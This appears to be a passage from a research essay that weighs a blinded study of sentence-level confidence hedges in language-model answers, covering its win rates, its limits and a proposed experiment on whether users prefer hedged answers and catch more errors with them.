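Liu and colleagues' method produces confidence scores sentence by sentence, which makes local hedges possible. Their blinded preference study might therefore seem to support the reply. (Yona is an author of both papers.) Three graduate students who work with language models compared the new method with an earlier one on 120 examples, made from 60 questions and two models. For each example, they saw three answers from each method in random order. These are the new method's win rates, counting a tie as half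 a win:

| Quality of the hedges | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Variety | 98% |
| Naturalness | 98% |
| Helpfulness | 95% |
| Suitability for the context | 96% |

The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, and results this lopsided are unlikely to be due to the small sample. But both methods produced hedged answers in every comparison, so the study can't show whether people would choose a hedged answer over an unhedged one.

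The earlier method was also easy to beat on style. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, it gave answers such as "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." The new method named a producer and added that it was not very confident. Raters could see that its other two answers named different producers, whereas an ordinary user gets only one answer.

The instructions told the raters to ignore whether answers were correct. "Helpfulness" meant helping the user decide how far to rely on the information, but the raters judged this only by reading the answers. Nobody measured whether the hedges changed what users relied on. The sample answers are also mostly one sentence long, which makes it hard to compare a local hedge with a general one.

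The study answers one part of the objection by showing that hedges don't have to be clumsy or repetitive, and that a model can adapt them to a student or a professional adviser. It leaves open whether ordinary users would accept them, and whether marking only the doubtful part of a long answer makes people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt the second, because highlighting the uncertain words in medical answers made people agree with the AI more.

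A direct test would show ordinary users the same long answer in three versions: one without hedges, one with a general warning, and one with a hedge only on the doubtful claim. Researchers would record which version people preferred and, in separate groups, which errors they caught. If people preferred the unhedged version but caught more errors when only the doubtful claim was hedged, a developer who trained on those preferences would remove the hedges that helped people catch errors.
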